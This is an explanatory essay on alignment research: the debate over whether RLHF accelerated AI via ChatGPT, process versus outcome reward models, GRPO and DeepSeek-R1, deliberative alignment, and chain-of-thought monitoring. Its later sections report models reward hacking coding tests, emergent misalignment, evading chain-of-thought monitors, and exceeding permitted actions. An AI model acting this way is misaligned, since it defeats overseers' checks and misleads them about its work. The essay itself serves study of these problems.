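Christiano thought that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income when he wrote, because imitation learning (supervised fine-tuning on good examples) worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought somebody else would have developed it by then. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so Christiano thought he would have developed RLHF or something equally good without the earlier work on it.

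Christiano also argued that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, that they aren't trying to speed it up, and that each extra researcher in a crowded field adds less than the last. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

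His other main argument was that holding back RLHF would lead to a faster jump later. People would underestimate language models for longer and spend less on them. Once they noticed their mistake, spending would rise quickly from a lower starting point. Christiano would rather have AI transform society when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because spending has much more room to increase suddenly from $1 billion. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so a slow start followed by a rush would waste much of the time gained. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. One commenter replied that it would be better if everyone then decided not to rush.

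If RLHF was coming anyway, one can fairly ask what good it did to develop it early. Habryka complained that people had defended RLHF work to him by saying it might not happen otherwise, while also denying that it would make much commercial difference. Christiano answered that safety researchers did the work before it was worth much money, when starting early did little to speed up the race, and that they could then move on to harder problems.

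That answer is coherent, but it requires the early start to have been useful, and Christiano conceded a lot on this point. He had expected the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF, such as debate, to start working with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods that suited smaller models. He found this criticism more convincing than the claim that RLHF had done harm. He thought the better argument for harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train the large language models themselves.

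### Habryka's case: it removed a commercial bottleneck

Habryka was baffled that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was a much better model than GPT-3 even before RLHF, and he seems to have been right. But Habryka also argued that earlier chatbots had failed largely because companies couldn't stop them from saying controversial things. He thought that writing enough good examples to prevent this would take far more work than having people rank a model's replies, and would give developers less precise control.

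OpenAI's account supports him in part. Its launch announcement credits RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". OpenAI also identifies a problem with supervised training: the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the person writing the example knows. Suppose a trainer writes a correct answer about an obscure battle that was missing from the model's earlier training data. From that example, the model can learn to sound confident about other obscure battles without learning the facts about them.

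Habryka argued that RLHF wasn't inevitable because no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put this gap at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He didn't count Anthropic, an AI company that many former OpenAI employees had joined. He also didn't count Schulman, who he believed was partly motivated by safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. He would have been impressed by an RLHF team at an organisation with no ties to Christiano's circle.

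This is a demanding test because the circle was wide enough to include DeepMind, which had co-written the 2017 paper and had since hired Irving. The absence of an independent team by 2022 may mean that nobody else would have thought of the method for years, or that other companies saw no need to hurry until ChatGPT showed them how valuable a chatbot could be.

### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

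Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, so the two worked through the numbers.

Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting what companies such as Google spend internally. He thought the total could swing by about half from year to year, and that about half of the swing depended on which products took off. That leaves $50 billion to $125 billion that depends on products, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that. He didn't think this share was excessive for the most successful AI product so far. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after the bank UBS estimated it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

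Christiano had objected that if every important cause received this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the variation to be explained. He then pointed out a flaw in this objection, which is that some independent causes push investment up while others push it down, so the total depends on the sum of their variances rather than the sum of the sizes of their effects. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of only $100 billion (√100 × $10 billion).

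Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure, 2% to 5% of the total, once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He estimated that a lasting increase of that size would make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, arrive one or two weeks sooner. If the increase lasted only a year, he estimated less than a week.

The one-year figure depends on how much progress extra money buys. If progress were proportional to spending, 2% to 5% more money for a year would gain 1 to 2.6 weeks. If 10% more money speeds progress up by only 3%, because good researchers are scarce and the best ideas already have funding, the gain is 0.3 to 0.8 weeks, which agrees with Christiano's figure. He estimated that the overall delay would have been one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

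Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks. It was higher than Christiano's mostly because Habryka believed that much of the new money would go to organisations trying to build AGI, and would therefore speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as other spending on AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka attributed the rest to a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and to the extra investment attracting still more.

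Neither man had measured the multiplier. Habryka said he had previously guessed at a factor of ten between AGI research and AI applications, but was very uncertain about it. The $10 billion that started the argument therefore mattered less than how the money was spent and how long the funding continued. Habryka was at least as worried about the number of competitors as about the weeks. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI labs, and expected regulation to be harder with both of them in the race.

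All these figures are for ChatGPT, and Habryka and Christiano disagreed about how much of its effect depended on RLHF. Habryka said at least half, which would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, which would put RLHF's share close to zero.

ChatGPT's effect on investment also depends on how long the world would have waited for a similar product. Christiano thinks people had badly underestimated language models and would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same investment, ChatGPT only brought it forward. Starting an extra $10 billion a year three and a half months early adds about $3 billion.

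### The same base model with and without reinforcement learning

The best evidence on RLHF's share comes from two GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It trained the second with a reward model and PPO, and released it a few days before ChatGPT.

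On standard tests, reinforcement learning made little difference. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, compared the models on nine kinds of language task, such as finding names in a text or answering questions about a passage. They concluded that text-davinci-003 was about as good as its predecessor on most of them and worse on two: judging whether a review is positive and whether two sentences mean the same thing. The sentence-matching result is shaky, since they also list text-davinci-003 as the best model at this task when the prompt contains no examples.

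Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* found a larger difference, though the company had an interest in the result because it supplied the human feedback for the newer model, text-davinci-003. It had both models sort 250 restaurant and shop reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With no worked examples in the prompt, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older one's, and about equal to what the older one achieved with examples. With four examples, the older model did slightly better, at 91.6% against 87.2%. The newer model was also much better at writing rhyming verse. Its summaries were about 65% longer, which some readers would prefer and others would not.

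Both men can cite these results as support. Reinforcement learning seems to have added little that a skilled user couldn't already get from text-davinci-002, as Christiano said. But most people don't write prompts with four worked examples. A method that makes this unnecessary could be worth a lot commercially without adding much capability, which is close to what Habryka meant by a bottleneck.

Users also disagreed. A developer who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year commented under Christiano's post that the big improvement had come with text-davinci-002 and that the next step was much less clear. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests but thought ChatGPT was much better at dialogue from the first day.

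A more basic weakness of the comparison is that text-davinci-002 had already learned from human preferences in a simple way, because raters chose many of the outputs it was trained on. Comparing it with text-davinci-003 shows roughly what the reward model and PPO added, provided that OpenAI changed nothing else, which commenters doubted. It can't show what would have happened if nobody had collected any human judgements.

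### Sydney

Habryka thought he had a better test within weeks. Early in 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which soon became notorious under its internal name, Sydney, for hostile and erratic replies. OpenAI told Heaven that Bing ran on one of its next-generation models, which Microsoft had customised for search. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained the model on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Microsoft had spent months on the next best method and still didn't have a viable product. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

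Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot, both trained without RLHF, did not. Branwen noted that Sydney also read web pages while answering, and that users were planting pages to provoke it. ChatGPT could not be provoked this way at the time.

A later remark by Schulman counts against Habryka's reading. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that OpenAI had fine-tuned early versions of GPT-4 with the full reinforcement-learning process it used for its instruction-following models. He said the results were sometimes amazing, but the models often made things up and occasionally gave "pretty unhinged outputs". A strong new model could therefore misbehave even after RLHF, so Sydney's behaviour is weak evidence that Microsoft had skipped RLHF.

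Still, Sydney exposed a gap in the earlier comparison. Tests such as those run by Ye and colleagues measure average performance on ordinary questions, while a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot also cares about its worst replies to people who are trying to embarrass it. Another commenter under Christiano's post offered a guess, which they called pretty uninformed, that RLHF has a modest advantage over supervised training in producing good answers and a larger one in avoiding bad ones. That would explain why the benchmark results supported Christiano's view while Habryka saw a commercial breakthrough.

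### What the participants said later

In March 2023 several of ChatGPT's makers told Heaven that they didn't understand why it had become so popular. Leike said that it was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. But he thought it was more aligned with what people wanted from it. Liam Fedus, another OpenAI researcher, said that adding conversational data had made a big difference. Their account makes it hard to attribute ChatGPT's success to a leap in capability. It doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from RLHF and how much from the conversational data, which could have been used for supervised training.

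In the interview, Patel asked Schulman whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting text it would never have produced on its own. But he said that with several rounds of people editing the model's outputs and training it on the corrected versions, "you could have gotten pretty close". He added that this would have been non-trivial and a bit like reinforcement learning.

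He also thought the chat format had made the raters' work easier, because "Complete this text in a helpful way" is a confusing instruction, while most people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. He said the team came to chat through an earlier project on answering questions with a web browser, where users wanted to ask follow-up questions. This fits Christiano's picture of a team looking for something useful to build.

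Schulman's answer is probably the best available evidence of what would have happened without RLHF, although he helped build ChatGPT and is relying on memory. It suggests that a company could have made something similar without RLHF, but with more work and perhaps a delay of months. That is a larger effect than Christiano's "nearly as well" implies.

According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview, Schulman also thinks that a few people with full hindsight could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. If he is right, the timing of chatbots depended heavily on what people happened to try, as Habryka tended to believe. The missing knowledge would also have included how to train a good base model, which did not come from RLHF.

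Christiano kept his view. In a footnote he added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* long after publication, he wrote that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour compared with the alternatives. He also denied that bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week was a major downside.

Later chat models offer only limited evidence in this dispute. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, which Lambert's textbook covers as an alternative to classical RLHF. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave an exact solution that links the best model's probabilities to the reward. Direct preference optimisation inverts that formula, so developers can train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Its success shows that PPO is replaceable. But it still learns from human preferences and grew out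 of research on RLHF, so it can't show how quickly the field would have found a substitute without that research.

### What would settle it

An experiment could settle the technical part of the dispute. Researchers would take one base model about as strong as GPT-3.5 and train it in three ways: with a single round of supervised fine-tuning, with the repeated editing that Schulman described, and with RLHF. They would use the same dialogues and spend the same amount on human labour for each. They would then offer all three versions through the same chat page and record how many people came back and how badly each version behaved when users attacked it. If the version trained by repeated editing kept its users and behaved well under attack, Habryka's bottleneck would look small.

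The commercial part of the dispute depends more on documents. Microsoft's training records would show whether Sydney was trained with RLHF. Google's and Microsoft's budgets and release plans from before November 2022 would show how much they already intended to spend, and whether Google was holding LaMDA back because it couldn't control what the chatbot said. Evidence that an unconnected lab was already building an RLHF system would support Christiano.

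The conversion from dollars to weeks is harder to check, because nobody can rerun the years after 2022 with $10 billion less. Better estimates of how progress responds to spending would narrow the range, but they would have to separate spending on AGI research from spending on AI products, since Habryka's multiplier depends on that difference.

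## Reward models and the rise of reasoning models, 2021 to 2026

Christiano and Habryka were arguing about chatbots, but the next big jump in capability came from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024. If these models also grew out of alignment research, then that research has contributed much more to recent AI progress than one popular chatbot.

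Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, and some of the people who developed RLHF later studied rewards for reasoning. But the reward for reasoning now usually comes from an automatic check rather than a model of human judgement, so it isn't clear how much of the earlier RLHF work was needed to build reasoning models.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model to evaluate solutions to maths word problems. A language model generated many solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one that the reward model rated most likely to be correct. The training labels were easy to produce because a program could compare each solution's final number with the known answer. Researchers call a reward model trained this way an outcome reward model.

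Outcome labels don't show where a solution went wrong, and they can reward bad reasoning. Suppose a problem asks how far a snail crawls in 2 hours at 2 metres an hour. A model that adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them still gets the right answer, 4, and receives full credit.

A process reward model judges each step instead. Training one, called process supervision, usually requires people to read the solutions and mark the mistakes. Alignment researchers had their own reasons to want process supervision. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit research lab, argued for supervising the process rather than the outcome because they worried that a system rewarded only for results might find strategies that people can't understand.

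Later that year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a language task, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). One of them, Irving, had been on OpenAI's RLHF team. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model a set of school maths problems called GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error was the share of 1,319 test problems that the model got wrong. The trace error was the share of correctly answered problems in which the reasoning contained a mistake, according to people who checked 200 solutions from each model. The researchers reported the two separately for a safety reason, which was that wrong answers are easy to filter out but faulty reasoning behind a right answer tends to go unnoticed.

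For the outcome-based approach, the researchers trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For the process-based approach, they fine-tuned it on solutions written by people. The final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but the trace error rate was 19.8% for the outcome-based approach and 11.4% for the process-based one. When the researchers added an outcome reward model to choose among 96 solutions, the final-answer error rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8%, and the trace error rates to 12.4% and 4.4%. Rewarding outcomes therefore produced nearly as many right answers as training on human solutions, but with more errors in the reasoning.

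People marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labelled steps, but the process reward model trained on them was only slightly better than the outcome reward model at choosing solutions. Unexpectedly, the outcome reward model's scores agreed better with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, perhaps because sound arithmetic is easier to recognise than an error that happens to lead to the right answer. The system with the lowest errors on both measures combined human-written solutions with reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model. It had a final-answer error of 12.7% and a trace error of 3.4%, compared with previous bests of 16.8% and 14.0%. The trace errors are rough estimates, since the 3.4% becomes 0% if both raters must agree on a mistake and 6.8% if one is enough.

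### A negative alignment tax?

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. The team, which included Leike and Schulman, fine-tuned the base version of GPT-4 and used MATH, a set of competition problems. Hired labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In experiments with smaller models, labels on solutions chosen in roughly this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

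The researchers scored a whole solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct, so one doubtful step was enough to give a solution a low score. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.34, while one with scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.9 gets 0.69.

The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than both an outcome reward model and taking the most common answer, and its lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from. On more than 200 questions from recent science and maths exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the most common answer.

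The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test on smaller models. They used their large process reward model instead of human labellers to give different kinds of label to identical sets of solutions. The models trained on step labels still performed better. Dataset size probably explains why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference, since a small number of step labels does about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

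Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. They considered it safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, and because a model can't earn rewards by exploiting a gap between the outcome measure and what people want. It also gave better results. They said nobody knew whether this would hold outside maths.

They had measured only the performance half of this claim. They graded solutions by their final answers and, unlike Uesato and colleagues, did not report how often a correct answer was reached through an incorrect step. They also did not use the reward model to train the language model that wrote the solutions, so they couldn't find out whether a model in training would learn to exploit the reward model's errors. If the tax includes extra cost as well as lost performance, collecting 800,000 human labels is a substantial tax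 compared with using a free answer key.

### From PPO to GRPO

Choosing the best of many solutions improves the results without changing the model. Developers need reinforcement learning to change the model itself, and they had used the PPO algorithm for InstructGPT.

PPO trains a model based on whether its outputs did better or worse than expected. In language-model training, a second network, called the value model, supplies the expectation by predicting the eventual reward at every point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that the value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The value model is also hard to train when the only reward comes at the end, and long chains of thought make this harder because the language model may later retract what it wrote.

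*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model. For each question, the language model writes a group of G answers, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread.

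Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a maths problem, and 4 of them are right. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong answer has one of −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.6. Training makes every word in the right answers somewhat more likely and every word in the wrong ones somewhat less likely. If 12 of the 16 were right, the advantages would be 0.6 for a right answer and −1.7 for a wrong one. A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect on training, as does a rare failure on an easy one.

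If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on maths before other subjects, leaves out these groups of answers.

DeepSeek first used GRPO with learned reward models, though the method is now closely associated with automatic checks. *DeepSeekMath* recommends GRPO for reward models because they usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. The paper also describes a process-supervision version that credits each word with the scores of the steps that finish after it. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%.

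### DeepSeek-R1 and the answer key

OpenAI described o1's training only in general terms. DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), so its model is the best case for examining what alignment research contributed to reasoning models.

DeepSeek first made an experimental model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without fine-tuning it on human-written solutions beforehand. DeepSeek rewarded the model for giving a correct final answer or writing code that passed the tests, and gave it a separate reward for marking its reasoning as separate from its answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no easy way to check them.

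On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded any of these changes in the solutions. The computing for this training would cost about $202,000 to rent, not counting the training of the base model.

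DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward to score highly without doing what its developers want. It lists process reward models under "Unsuccessful Attempts" and gives three reasons. First, the steps these models score are hard to define outside tidy maths problems. Second, judging whether a step is right is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect in bulk. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, which then needs retraining.

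DeepSeek agrees with Lightman and colleagues that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, which is what they had tested. DeepSeek had trouble with the step they had left for later. The two groups also had different goals. Lightman and colleagues wanted models to follow a process that people endorse, whereas DeepSeek suspected that human examples would hold its model back and hoped it would find ways of reasoning that people don't use.

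More recent papers raise the same concern about learned judges as DeepSeek. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that scoring individual steps with a process reward model makes the reward vulnerable to gaming again, a weakness that automatic checks had removed for final answers. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against relying on these models as the main reward, though it says they help a system learn which steps mattered.

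Process supervision, which rewards individual reasoning steps, has survived partly by replacing human judges with automatic scoring. Math-Shepherd, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), has a model continue a partial solution many times and scores the latest step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) has the model write its reasoning in a fixed format so that a program can check each claim against known rules or a solver and average the results.

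### What reasoning models inherited

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To turn it into a product, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in several stages, starting with readable examples and including two rounds of reinforcement learning. The second round brought back learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, much as in RLHF, except that another DeepSeek model, rather than people, judged them.

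DeepSeek used these preference rewards for only the last 400 of the round's 1,700 training steps, because longer training led to reward hacking. In one case it reported, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. The final round raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of how well a model answers users' requests, from 75.6 to 92.3, but raised its AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. So preference training seems to have made R1 a better assistant, while most of its skill at maths came from being rewarded for matching the answer key.

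R1 shares InstructGPT's training loop of producing outputs, scoring them and reinforcing the high-scoring ones. But DeepSeek loosened the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. It gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and reset the starting point to the latest version of the model every 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty altogether. The penalty is less necessary with an answer key, which, unlike a reward model, doesn't become unreliable when the model writes in a new way.

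RLHF was an alignment method because it learned a reward from people for goals that have no built-in score. DeepSeek dropped this learned reward for reasoning. A maths problem with a known answer has a built-in score, as an Atari game does. In this respect, reasoning models went back to the ordinary reinforcement learning that RLHF was meant to replace.

Alignment research probably still deserves some credit. The RLHF teams showed that reinforcement learning works on large language models, and they spent years building the software for it. DeepSeek's paper presents the InstructGPT recipe as standard and explains DeepSeek's method by how it differs. DeepSeek also found that its training data from the web contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model may have picked up some of what RLHF had taught them. To check that the reasoning wasn't copied from o1, DeepSeek applied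 the same training to a small maths model released before o1. That model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This makes copying from o1 an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that older chatbots' answers helped.

But there were other routes to a reasoning model. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Reasoner, which needs neither a reward model nor PPO. It fine-tunes a model on its own solutions that reach the right answer. Strong base models may have been harder to obtain than a suitable training method. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the large gains came only with bigger models. Reasoning models would probably have arrived without RLHF, perhaps somewhat later, but it is hard to see how they could have arrived without strong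 base models.

### Written reasoning as a safety tool

Alignment researchers soon found uses for reasoning models. As *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) explains, models write out their reasoning mainly because doing so improves their performance, but another model can then read that reasoning. Developers can also train a model to reason about how it should behave.

OpenAI did this in deliberative alignment, a method that Melody Guan and colleagues published in December 2024. Earlier safety training had mostly consisted of examples of good and bad answers, from which a model had to infer the rules. In deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the rules and practises applying them in its chain of thought. First, a model given the rules in its prompt writes reasoning and answers for difficult requests. The researchers keep the good ones, remove the rules from the prompts and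 fine-tune a model on the result, so that it has to recall the rules. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a judge model that is given the rules.

OpenAI reported that its models became better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules, and also refused fewer harmless requests. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still credits reasoning with allowing its models to follow specific policies and better resist attempts to bypass them.

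A model that reasons well won't necessarily reason about safety. When DeepSeek added jailbreak prompts to a set of risky questions, R1's rate of unsafe answers rose from 25.2% to 85.9%. For DeepSeek-V3, a model made from the same base without long reasoning, it rose from 17.6% to 36.4%. The rate for OpenAI's o1, which was trained with deliberative alignment, rose only from 9.0% to 12.1%. The comparison with o1 is imperfect because o1 declined to answer about 80% of the jailbreak prompts, and DeepSeek suspected that a separate filter was responsible. R1's own rate fell to 4.3% when DeepSeek added a filter. Still, the gap between R1 and V3 suggests that reasoning ability without enough safety training can make a model less safe.

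The other use of a model's chain of thought is monitoring. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and many co-authors, including researchers at competing AI companies, called chain-of-thought monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. A model may have to write down intermediate steps to succeed at a hard task. If it is planning something harmful, the plan may then appear in the text, where a second model can flag it before anyone is hurt.

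Process supervision can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Lightman and colleagues thought it was safer to reward good reasoning. But if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and behave just as badly. Bowen Baker, who co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, led later OpenAI research on this danger. Anyone who wants to use the chain of thought as evidence therefore has a reason not to train on its contents. DeepSeek also avoided scoring the content of R1-Zero's reasoning, but did so to give the model room to explore. R1's harmlessness reward, however, covered the reasoning as well as the answer.

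Keeping the reasoning readable can also reduce performance. DeepSeek gave R1 a small reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left maths scores about the same but slightly lowered coding scores, so the alignment tax was positive but small.

### How far developers can rely on it

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work. The model must need a chain of thought for complex reasoning, the text must be readable, and it must reflect the computation the model actually performed. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than one that sees only the model's actions. Any of these conditions can fail; for instance, a model may settle on an answer first and write a plausible justification afterwards.

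Reports from 2026 suggest that monitoring is getting harder. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all disclosed monitoring problems with their strongest models, although Google DeepMind still describes its model's reasoning as legible and informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that the model is better aligned than its predecessor but less monitorable. The model has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and it can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in a secret code. It concluded that developers need ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on its written reasoning.

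More capable models can also do more without written reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that GPT-6 Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks with no chain of thought. Safety researchers gained access to written reasoning because it made models more capable, and companies have little commercial reason to keep it if models can manage without it. The researchers propose that companies regularly publish measurements for each condition, partly to reassure one another that competitors are accepting the same disadvantages. OpenAI published its results for Astra, which drew considerable criticism, but released the model anyway.

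### When the model cheats

Automatic checks are harder to exploit than learned judges, but models can exploit them too. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the check runs the program on five lists. A program that stores the five correct outputs will pass even though it can't sort. OpenAI and DeepMind worried about this problem in 2017, and it now arises in the training that produces the most capable models.

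In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tests, a form of reward hacking, also became misaligned in other ways, even though training had not rewarded that other behaviour. The models learned to cheat in environments that Anthropic uses to train its real products.

It isn't yet clear how general this is. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found some of the effect outside a company's production systems. The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, hoping it won't come to see itself as breaking the rules. Anthropic had found this helpful. In the institute's experiments, a prompt that asked the model to hack led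 to the most misalignment on average. But a reader of the paper pointed out that misalignment was rare on all but one test and that the margins of error were fairly wide, so the two results may not conflict.

Developers have a commercial reason to fix reward hacking, since customers don't want code that only appears to work. Better checks should make models both more useful and more honest about what they have done. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's improved alignment to changes in how it grades outputs during reinforcement learning. After its agents took unauthorised actions involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI reports that the previous model, without the safeguards used in its products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The company later added to the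 system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, partly because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

In a 2026 review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined from one production model to the next, and it suspects that better training environments were the reason. But its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the misalignment was, and it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce.

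## Scalable oversight from proposal to training signal, 2018 to 2026

Answer keys and software tests can reward only work that a program can check, which rules out research plans, legal opinions and summaries of long reports. People can score such work as long as they understand it. When they don't, they will tend to reward work that looks good, and a model trained on their scores will learn to produce it, including work with flaws they can't see. Scalable oversight, in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger system, is an attempt to solve this problem.

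Alignment researchers took up scalable oversight because they expected AI systems to become too capable for people to judge. But a method that rewards work people can't fully check can also train models to do that work. OpenAI acknowledged both uses from the start. When it announced a method called debate in May 2018, it said it hoped the method would eventually produce AI that could do much harder intellectual work than people can while still respecting human preferences (*AI safety via debate*, 2018).

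### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI agents. Both agents see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

Suppose the agents disagree about how many prime numbers there are below 1,000. The right answer is 168, but one agent says 169. It must then give separate totals for the numbers below 500 and the numbers from 500 up. The true totals are 95 and 73, so at least one of its totals is wrong, and the honest agent points to that half. After about ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking whether it is prime, without counting the primes.

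Whether this works on ordinary questions depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who can only check a proposed answer can settle the problems in a class called NP. If the same judge watches a perfectly played debate, the class grows to PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result is encouraging, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't predict how well debate will work in practice.

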